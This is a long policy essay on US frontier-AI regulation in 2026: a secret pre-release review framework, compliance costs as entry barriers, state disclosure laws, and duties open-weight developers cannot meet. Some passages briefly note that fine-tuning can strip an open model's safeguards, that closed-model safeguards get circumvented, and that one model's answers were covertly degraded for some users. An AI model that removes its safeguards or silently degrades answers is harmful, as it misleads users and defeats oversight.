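On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), from the Chinese business news service 第一财经, the order gave agencies 60 days to complete two main tasks. They had to set up a classified process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out or defend against cyber attacks, and write a voluntary framework that would give the government and selected "trusted partners" access to such models for up to 30 days before release. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that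 an earlier plan would have made a 90-day review mandatory.

The order explicitly ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at first, as the government had requested. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after such an example, no developer could treat the framework as voluntary.

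In July the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office in charge of the project, sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies submitted their edits jointly, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, cited in 杨's *特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*. All three are founders of the Forum, and the same three were planning the Standards Authority in September. A White House official said that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

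On 3 August the administration announced that it had met its deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day about a dozen companies went through it at the White House. 第一财经 reports that Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among them and that only the companies at the meeting received the details. Smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the previews, according to The Next Web, which cites the news site Semafor.

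Three companies edited the draft, about a dozen heard the details, and everyone else had no access. Forum membership does not explain the difference, since Nvidia had access even though it is not a member and campaigns for open models. Company size seems a better explanation.

### The letter and the lawsuit

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The R Street Institute, which prefers private governance, also signed. The signatories argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture, and entrench" those companies' models.

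The word "may" is appropriate, since the signatories had not seen the framework either and cited no developer that had lost business because of it. None of them develops AI models, although they argue in the letter on behalf of smaller and open-source labs.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) weakens part of their case. It cites three people familiar with the policy who said that the policy would not apply to open-weight models at all. If so, developers of open models have little to comply with and lose little by not knowing the details. A smaller company with a closed model is worse off because the threshold is secret, so the company can't tell whether its next model will be covered and can't plan a release date around the review.

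The exemption also makes it hard to see the framework as capture by strict rules, because the companies that edited the draft would have to submit to the review and their open-weight competitors would not. Capture by weak rules fits better, since the plan went from a mandatory 90 days to a voluntary 30. But that change came before the three companies edited the July draft, and other people in the administration also wanted light regulation. Anthropic's treatment in June doesn't suggest that the company was in control either. Losing two products to a sudden order gave it good reason to want a written procedure, even one that didn't disadvantage anyone else.

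Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September it sued four government bodies to enforce the request. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models, but objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

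In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to the text of the framework, its legal basis, the identity of the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies take part in a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wrote to the administration early in October about industry's influence on the framework. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

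The refusal did reveal a little, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which has 30 records and 60 pages:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government says covers the legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI labs, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

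The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice to justify withholding the framework. The privilege is a little odd for a finished document that officials had reviewed with a dozen companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November.

The 28 messages may be more informative than the framework. The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received, so the list of who gets a powerful new model early appears to start with the developer's own customers. That gives the leading developers some influence over how the policy works in practice, although a company would normally choose its own first customers anyway. Officials were evidently clearing customers more than a month before they finished the framework for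 doing so, since the earliest message dates from 25 June, one day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6.

All this is good evidence that the three companies had privileged access. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies used it to change the framework, or in whose favour, without seeing the draft, the companies' edits and the final text.

### The case for closed groups

There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because publishing exactly which attacks the government tests for would show attackers which ones it doesn't. Publishing an unrepaired flaw that one developer reported to another would also help attackers. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that the world would need "trusted and credible channels" for information about what frontier models can do and the risks they pose, referring mainly to getting information from the companies to the public and policymakers.

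Small groups are also faster. The executive order gave officials 60 days, whereas drafting the EU Code took from autumn 2024 to July 2025, and several generations of models came out in that time. And most companies will never build a model near the frontier, so they have little experience to contribute on how to test one.

These arguments support keeping some things secret and some meetings small, but they don't support keeping the whole framework secret. The Next Web points out that officials could publish the parameters of a review, such as who conducts it and how long it takes, without publishing the test contents, because an attacker would learn little from those parameters. The Forum's own brief on biological safety tests makes a similar distinction.

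The signatories of the September letter accept this distinction. They concede that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, although The Next Web says they don't engage with the case for secrecy. They want the standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. Publishing the "operational details" could be a problem if they include the tests themselves, but the rest seems hard to refuse on security grounds. In their August letter, five Democratic senators argued that secrecy creates a security risk of its own, because buyers may turn to Chinese models if they come to see American ones as subject to a "black-box" government process (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

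The need for speed is also a better reason for keeping the drafting group small than for staying silent afterward, since publishing the finished text would have taken an afternoon. As for relevance, companies that build frontier models know most about building them, but others are affected too. Hospitals and banks, for example, will have to defend themselves against new models' capabilities, and may have views on who should get access 30 days early. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects on these grounds to governance by private meeting. She notes that the accord signed at the White House in September approves regular meetings at which AI companies will "establish standards and best practices". Standards agreed at those meetings could reach the government without a public comment period.

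### Telling useful selectivity from unfair advantage

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the July draft of the White House framework, the companies' joint edits and the final version. If the companies corrected an unworkable deadline or protected their trade secrets, they provided the sort of expertise governments consult industry for. But if they wrote one of their own internal tests into the definition of a covered model, competitors that use other methods would have good reason to complain.

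How much the early preview disadvantages latecomers also depends on when officials brief them. If officials brief each developer as soon as its models come near the threshold, the disadvantage would be very small. But officials could also tell a newcomer about the review only a week before its planned release, after the largest companies have had months to prepare.

The best test of whether the Forum shuts out competitors is how it handles an application from a developer that clearly meets its published criteria. Refusing without good reasons would be evidence of exclusion. Admitting an outspoken critic such as Cohere would remove most of the suspicion. It would also help to know what members share through the private channel. Sharing warnings about stolen weights is a good reason to keep a group small, but sharing release dates or lobbying plans is not.

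Even with customers' names redacted, the 28 messages about trusted partners would show how many partners each developer had cleared, and submission dates would show how long each clearance took. If the largest companies' customers were typically cleared in three days and a smaller rival's in three weeks, it would be hard to attribute the difference to security.

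## Compliance costs as an entry barrier

A safety rule can keep competitors out of a market without banning anyone. If complying costs every company the same amount, the burden is far heavier for a small company than a large one, and some founders may decide not to start. The cost then acts as an entry barrier, which is a cost or condition that a new competitor must meet and that protects the companies already in the market. Smaller AI developers such as Luminance fear that rules shaped by the largest companies will become entry barriers.

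The large companies would have to obey the same rule, though, so it isn't obvious why they would want it.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how a company can gain from a cost that it has to pay itself. They modeled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If a new rule makes production more expensive for everyone, the small firms cut their output, the market price goes up, and the dominant firm sells at the higher price. If the price rises by more than the dominant firm's average cost does, its profit goes up even if it sells no more than before. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a dominant firm that doesn't meet it might still gain by changing how much it sells.

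The size of the price rise depends on how customers and small firms react. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the model implies that, roughly,

price rise = M ÷ (1 + D ÷ ((1 − s) × F))

Here M is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and s is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers cut their purchases by D percent and small firms expand their output by F percent.

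If a dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, D is 0.5 and F is 1, a rule that adds $9 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by $4. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost. If customers were four times as sensitive to price, the price would rise by only $1.50, and the rule would be much less attractive to the dominant firm.

Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising rivals' costs can pay off immediately, and it works even if nobody leaves the market. One of their examples is an industry-wide wage agreement, which hurt small, labour-intensive firms more than large, mechanised ones. Another is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Critics of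 the Frontier Model Forum have something close to the second example in mind.

Salop and Scheffman treat harm to consumers separately from the dominant firm's profit. They note that if a strategy also increases demand, consumers can be better off even at a higher price. An AI safety standard might increase demand by making hospitals or banks trust the product more.

The theory also fits AI less well than critics tend to assume. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional work on raising rivals' costs deals with variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. Much of the cost of an AI safety law is fixed. Writing a safety framework takes about as much work for a model with ten thousand users as for one with a hundred million. A fixed cost doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives small firms no direct reason to raise their prices.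 It helps incumbents mainly by driving a competitor out or discouraging one from entering.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety law costs each developer $5 million a year. The table compares three developers of very different sizes, and its last column shows what happens if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of what any AI law costs.

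| Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, compliance costs as a share of revenue are a thousand times higher for the smallest company than for the largest. If the smallest company's profit is 10 percent of its revenue, compliance costs would consume all of it. The exemption removes that burden, but the medium-sized company, which may well be the more serious competitor, still bears a hundred times the burden of the largest.

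An exemption that ends at a fixed revenue threshold can also discourage growth. For example, a developer with revenue of $490 million and a profit margin of 20 percent that grew to $510 million would make another $4 million in profit but take on $5 million in compliance costs, leaving it $1 million worse off. It would only have to grow a little more to recover the loss, but a cautious board might still delay a product launch for a year to avoid it.

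In practice, the giant would probably pay more than $5 million, because it releases more models and has more to report. But it is unlikely to pay a thousand times as much as a company with a thousandth of its revenue.

### What happened after the GDPR

Glucina complained that the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) burden smaller AI companies. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, so economists have had time to measure what it did to competition. Their results are the closest thing to a test of her worry.

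Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by nearly as much, so people would have wanted some of the missing apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the law would reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 percent, not counting the value of the extra privacy.

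They also surveyed 650 German app developers, of whom 85 percent complained of administrative burdens and 48 percent of additional costs. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had developed an app and then decided not to launch it. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) thought that Janßen and colleagues had mostly measured Google's removal of old apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it then removed old ones on a large scale for the first time. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day, well before the GDPR came into force. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, showed no comparable drop in 2018, although the GDPR applied there too.

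This seriously weakens the finding that a third of apps left because of the GDPR, but it matters less for the finding about new apps. The Oxford researchers compared the total number of apps in each store, whereas Janßen and colleagues also counted new apps. Roughly 200,000 new apps appeared in each store every quarter until mid-2017, and by late 2018 the number had halved in both. Google's clear-out can't explain the fall in Apple's store, but something else could have deterred developers from both stores at the same time. Since the GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, there was hardly an unaffected group of developers to compare them with.

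Neither finding shows that large companies gained, but Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) examined that question more directly in *Privacy & market concentration*. Throughout 2018, they visited more than 27,000 leading websites while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which outside vendors' servers each site contacted for advertising, hosting, visitor measurement and social media. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. They had mostly kept the big ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook driving the increase.

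Overall, both effects had faded by the end of 2018. In advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still 6.3 percent higher at the end of the year. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could go back to their old habits. The fading therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the market had adapted to the law.

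This study is especially relevant to AI because the small vendors lost business when websites chose to drop them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the websites may have seen large vendors as better at their job or as a smaller legal risk. If so, exempting small vendors from paperwork would not have prevented their losses, and might even have made them look riskier.

The GDPR covers a vast number of companies, most of them far smaller than Google. American legislators have aimed their frontier AI laws at a handful of the largest developers, although a much broader scheme was once under consideration.

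### From licences to thresholds

On 16 May 2023, two months before the Forum's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could take a licence away from a company that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. He also said the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source projects.

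Critics saw a market leader asking the government to keep competitors out. Within weeks, Andreessen warned of a protected cartel. At the hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM builds AI and sells it to businesses, so it had its own reasons to prefer that approach.

A licence can harm a newcomer more than a reporting duty can, because the newcomer has to wait for permission. If a start-up spends $20 million a month and waits three months for a decision, it loses $60 million, twelve times the compliance cost in the worked example. An established company can keep selling its existing models while it waits. Officials also have to judge whether an applicant is competent, which is harder when the company has no record. Altman's promise to spare small companies would stop helping a start-up once it was no longer small.

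There is also an economic argument for regulating the leaders closely. In the September 2023 working paper *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a great deal but running it costs little, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. Competition may then be too weak to force companies to offer safe and reliable products, and regulators may have to set quality standards, as they do for public utilities. But Vipra and Korinek also warned that incumbents could lobby to deter new companies. They expected fierce competition among models behind the frontier and saw less need for intervention there.

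Altman later turned against requiring approval, telling senators in May 2025 that it would be disastrous to make companies get government permission before releasing powerful models. The states that later passed laws required disclosure instead of licences.

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, has two thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same two thresholds.

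| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Short report on each new model; serious incidents reported within 15 days | Short report on each new model; serious incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developers only | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus a filing with the state and a share of the regulator's costs |
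| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The short report is not much of a burden. It must list the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on using it. Most companies already publish this information to attract customers, and both laws accept a model card, the technical summary that developers often release with a model.

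A large developer must do much more. It must review its framework every year, and the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. Salop and Scheffman's product standard might work this way, through a law that requires companies to do what the leaders already do.

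But the competitors that would have to catch up are other very large companies. Brookings, an American think tank, estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five belong to the Forum, directly or through a parent company. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the coalition's own members and leaves most of their smaller competitors alone, so it does little to raise those competitors' costs.

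The thresholds also became more lenient during the legislative process. SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million and a requirement for independent audits was removed in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York originally identified large developers by the computing they used. The amendment that replaced this with the revenue test also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These changes suggest that any capture of the laws served to weaken the rules more than to tighten them.

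One New York provision somewhat resembles a licence. From January 2027, to operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years, and pay its share of the regulator's expenses. The statement lists owners, addresses and contact people. Officials don't have to approve the model, so a competent company should be able to complete the filing without delaying a release.

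Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit will probably cost more than a published report, and its price will depend partly on how many auditors know enough about frontier models to do one. If only a few do, the largest developers may book them first.

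### What smaller developers say

Glucina argues that a giant company can use whatever data it likes, win the market, and pay the fines later if a court finds that it broke intellectual property law. She says a small company can't take that risk, so it bears the cost of complying from the start.

The state AI laws are open to the same criticism. A $1 million fine is 0.002 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, and 0.2 percent for one just over the $500 million threshold. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The percentage makes the maximum fine grow with revenue for the largest companies, but €20 million could bankrupt a small developer. Under the New York law, frontier developers below the revenue threshold have reporting duties, but only large developers can be fined.

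Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, argues in the company's September 2026 essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. He accuses a few dominant companies of using fear to get competition rules bent in their favour, and calls them "a cartel by any other name".

One of Gomez's two historical examples is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) needed reliable ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. It gave three agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. Twenty-five years later, he writes, there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. His other example is a 1985 exemption from European competition law, which car manufacturers won by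 arguing that modern cars were too complex and too important to safety for anyone to be allowed to sell and repair them.

The SEC recognised several rating agencies beyond the original three in the 1980s and early 1990s, but these disappeared through mergers. In 2006 Congress created an open application process, and about ten agencies now have official status. The original three still issue the great majority of ratings. The unpublished criteria for recognition probably protected them, but so did their reputation and size, and publishing the criteria later did not undo their advantage.

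Gomez's examples are about needing permission to take part, and a revenue exemption wouldn't remove that need. If customers or regulators required approval from a body run by Cohere's competitors, Cohere could have trouble getting it even if the fee were small. This is a stronger argument against closed certification than against the California and New York laws, which don't require developers to get anyone's approval.

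Gomez also has a commercial interest in the dispute. Cohere sells AI to governments and companies that don't want to depend on American providers, and in June 2026 he warned that renting AI from abroad is a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). Cohere's deal for the German developer Aleph Alpha valued the merged company at around $20 billion. The merged company is small only compared with OpenAI or Google, and it may one day be large enough for the state laws to cover it in full.

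### Costs for companies below the threshold

A company exempt from the law may still face compliance costs. The lawyers Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expect most New York businesses not to be regulated directly but to be affected through "vendor diligence", the checks that customers make on their suppliers. For example, a bank that has read OpenAI's safety framework may ask a start-up with 30 employees for something similar, and the start-up may lose the contract if it refuses.

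Insurers could have the same effect. An insurer that covers a software company against claims could use a published list of what responsible developers do to judge the risk. The insurer might charge more to a company that doesn't follow the listed practices, or decline to cover it. This is plausible, but the GDPR research doesn't test it, and the early evidence on customers comes from websites choosing advertising vendors, not banks buying AI.

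The law's effect on a small company depends largely on what the company sells. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Unlike a company that trains its own model, such a company can often answer a customer's questions by passing on the model developer's report. The law then saves it some work, because the developer might otherwise have published less.

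A start-up whose investors hope for billions in revenue has to plan for the full set of duties, even if they won't apply for years. The thresholds may also change. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it might then need further legislation. So far, though, California has raised its revenue threshold. A revenue exemption also cannot help a developer with a duty it is unable to meet at any price, as happens with some rules for open-weight models.

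### Chips, staff and who has entered

All these costs look small beside the cost of building a frontier model, which Brookings puts at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Most new companies use existing models instead. Nine out of ten companies in the startup accelerator Y Combinator's summer 2025 group were built around AI, but nearly all depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Brookings.

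The threshold of 10²⁶ operations corresponds to spending on that scale. The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its V3 model, published in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Based on the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, that run used roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. At the same cost per operation, training a model at the threshold would cost around $170 million, and the hypothetical $5 million compliance bill would add 3 percent. The same bill would have nearly doubled the cost of DeepSeek's final run, but neither state law imposes requirements on a model that far below the threshold.

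Staff are expensive too. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed how widely it had made such offers. One such bonus would cover the hypothetical compliance bill for 20 years.

The economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed was therefore right that regulatory barriers hardly matter at the frontier when training costs a billion dollars. But computing gets cheaper, so over time more companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, and compliance will be a larger part of what they spend. The revenue threshold will matter more then, because it will be the only thing exempting developers with modest revenue from the full set of duties.

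High costs have not kept everyone out. In mid-2023, Vipra and Korinek counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leading developers, with Meta and various open-source projects behind them. At least four notable developers started that year: Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. None of them belongs to the Forum. Their models have been good enough to compete for customers, and several of these developers have released open weights. The technology writer Anil Dash (2026) estimates that free and open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, a pattern he calls "frontier minus six", and he regards them as good enough for most uses.

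The companies at the very top have changed less. The three that Brookings lists as the dominant builders are the same three that Vipra and Korinek put in the lead in 2023. Inflection, a well-funded start-up that signed the White House commitments that year, dropped out of the race in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Compliance costs played no obvious part in its exit. xAI needed $6 billion from investors in a single funding round in 2024, more than most founders could raise.

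All four newcomers started before California or New York had passed a law, so this record can't establish what the new laws do. If the thresholds discourage growth, developers should start to cluster just below them, with models trained on slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations or revenue that stops growing near $500 million. California's Department of Technology is well placed to look for this, since SB 53 requires it to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

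## Rules that open-weight developers cannot meet

If a law requires developers to be able to take a dangerous model out of use, a company that has published its model's weights can't comply, because it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. Even a large company can't solve this with money, as it could if the law required it to pay for an audit or hire people to write a safety framework.

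This complaint is separate from the one about compliance costs. Exempting small companies doesn't answer it, because neither Meta nor a university laboratory can recall a model it has published. The effect on competition could also be larger. Free open-weight models compete with the access that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so a rule that made open release illegal would remove many of their cheapest rivals at once.

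### Four duties

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can adapt the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can't take it back and usually can't see what people do with it. This makes it hard to meet four duties that a law might impose: securing the weights, monitoring use, withdrawing a model, and controlling later changes to it. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for companies that publish or host open models.

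Developers can't protect model weights from theft after publishing them, so whether an open-weight developer breaches a security rule depends on the rule's wording. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure *unreleased* weights, so publication doesn't violate it. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to protect a model until they publish its parameters or securely delete them. It also exempts any model less capable than at least one that people can already download, according to the text in *AI Act Documents*. This exemption also helps closed developers, who no longer have to protect a model under the Code once a more capable one is openly released.

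Monitoring is harder. The developer of a closed model can investigate suspicious requests and suspend the accounts behind them. By default, an open-weight developer sees none of these requests, whether people run the model at home or on rented computers. Kapoor and colleagues note that some companies specialise in hosting models and know which ones their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. But anyone could avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model privately.

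Legislators can also pressure the hosts. In July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, how the company kept the tools that others post on its site within the rules. Two days earlier, AI Forensics had reported that the site enabled people to make sexual images of others without their consent. A host can take down such a tool, though copies may survive elsewhere.

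For the same reason, an open-weight developer can't withdraw a model. It can stop offering the download and ask hosts to do the same, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. When the Commerce Department issued an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could take them offline for everyone. If it had published the weights, it could not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

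Developers also cannot control what others do to a published model. Users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. A licence can forbid this, but Kapoor and colleagues consider such restrictions hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. A law that made developers liable for every altered version would be technically possible to obey, but it would expose them to unlimited costs that few insurers would want to cover.

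The wording of the FRONTIER Act, a bill whose text Rep. Trahan's office (2026) published in July, could make it harder on careful open-weight developers than on permissive ones. The bill counts "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. If a licence lets anyone modify the model, modifying it is presumably authorised. But if a more careful developer's licence forbids modifications for dangerous purposes, those modifications could count as incidents that the developer never hears about.

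Open-weight developers can meet most other common duties. They can test a model before release, publish a safety framework and give outside evaluators access. Outsiders can also check the developers' results more easily when the weights are public.

### What open-source advocates have said

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can protect society. Its more than 1,800 signatories included Yann LeCun, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, two members of Hugging Face and Abeba Birhane, who later led the study of capture in news reports. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves about how to manage and release open-source AI, and they didn't ask for any particular exemption.

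Mozilla's later statements address the publication of model weights more directly. In a March 2024 letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla (2024) urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate such publication. In July 2026 Mozilla and Hugging Face signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which OpenAI and Google also signed. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Willison (2026) counted 235 corporate signatories at the start of August. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibiting open weights, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many independent teams can find flaws that one company would miss.

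When US senator Chris Murphy took up Anthropic's November 2025 warning of an AI-powered cyber attack, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun argued that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He sees a danger to culture and democracy if a handful of American and Chinese companies own all of these assistants. He considers the risks of misuse greatly overstated and compares limiting access to AI with limiting the printing press in the 15th century.

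LeCun has applied this view even to a company he accuses of seeking regulatory capture. After the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he condemned the decision, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

The printing press is a good comparison if a model is mainly a store of knowledge, and LeCun told his UN audience that language models mostly are. He made an exception for mathematics and coding, where he thinks they can invent new things. But breaking into computers is largely coding, so his exception covers one of the main dangers people worry about.

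Ng shares LeCun's suspicion of lobbying but concedes more about the risks. In early June 2026, in his newsletter The Batch, he complained of intense efforts to "suppress open source" and compared overregulation with the hundreds of hours of training that many US states require of professional hair braiders. But he called the cyber risk from new models legitimate. He expects defenders to win in the end because they can fix the flaws that AI finds, and he wants to shorten the time attackers have to exploit those flaws before they are fixed. He considered the White House's June order a reasonable compromise.

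Later that month, Ng (2026), in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to hinder competitors. Anthropic had restricted the use of Fable 5 for building rival language models, at first by weakening the model's answers without telling the affected users. This is fair evidence that a company may restrict competitors in the name of safety, but it concerns the terms of a closed product and involved no law on open weights.

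Delangue has mostly argued from the national interest. In June 2023 he told a House committee that open science and open-source AI were "extremely aligned with the American values and interests", according to VentureBeat. Three years later, Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, more than any other country's, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. Downloads are a poor measure of a model's quality, but the figure suggests that if only the United States restricted open release, people would still have plenty of open models to download, and fewer would be American.

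### Compared with what?

The Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to clarify marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Kapoor and colleagues propose estimating it for open models in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
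4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk beyond that level.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose an open model accurately explains how a dangerous virus spreads. If a web search turns up the same explanation, the model has added little. The open model can also be compared with a closed model that would have answered the same question. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, because people find ways around its safeguards too.

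They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They wrote that this didn't make the studies wrong, but that none of the six could establish by itself that open models had increased the risk to society.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, since attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for years, but considerable for sexual images made without consent. Users can fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, the fine-tuned models take little expertise to use, and such images had already harmed real people. Because many image models run on an ordinary laptop, they considered it hopeless to try to contain them all. They did think it feasible to crack down on the distribution of versions tailored to this abuse, which is more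 the job of hosts than of the original developer.

Their conclusion about software flaws is out of date because they assumed that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its policy proposals, the company's closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities by June 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. An open model with that ability would have let most attackers do considerably more.

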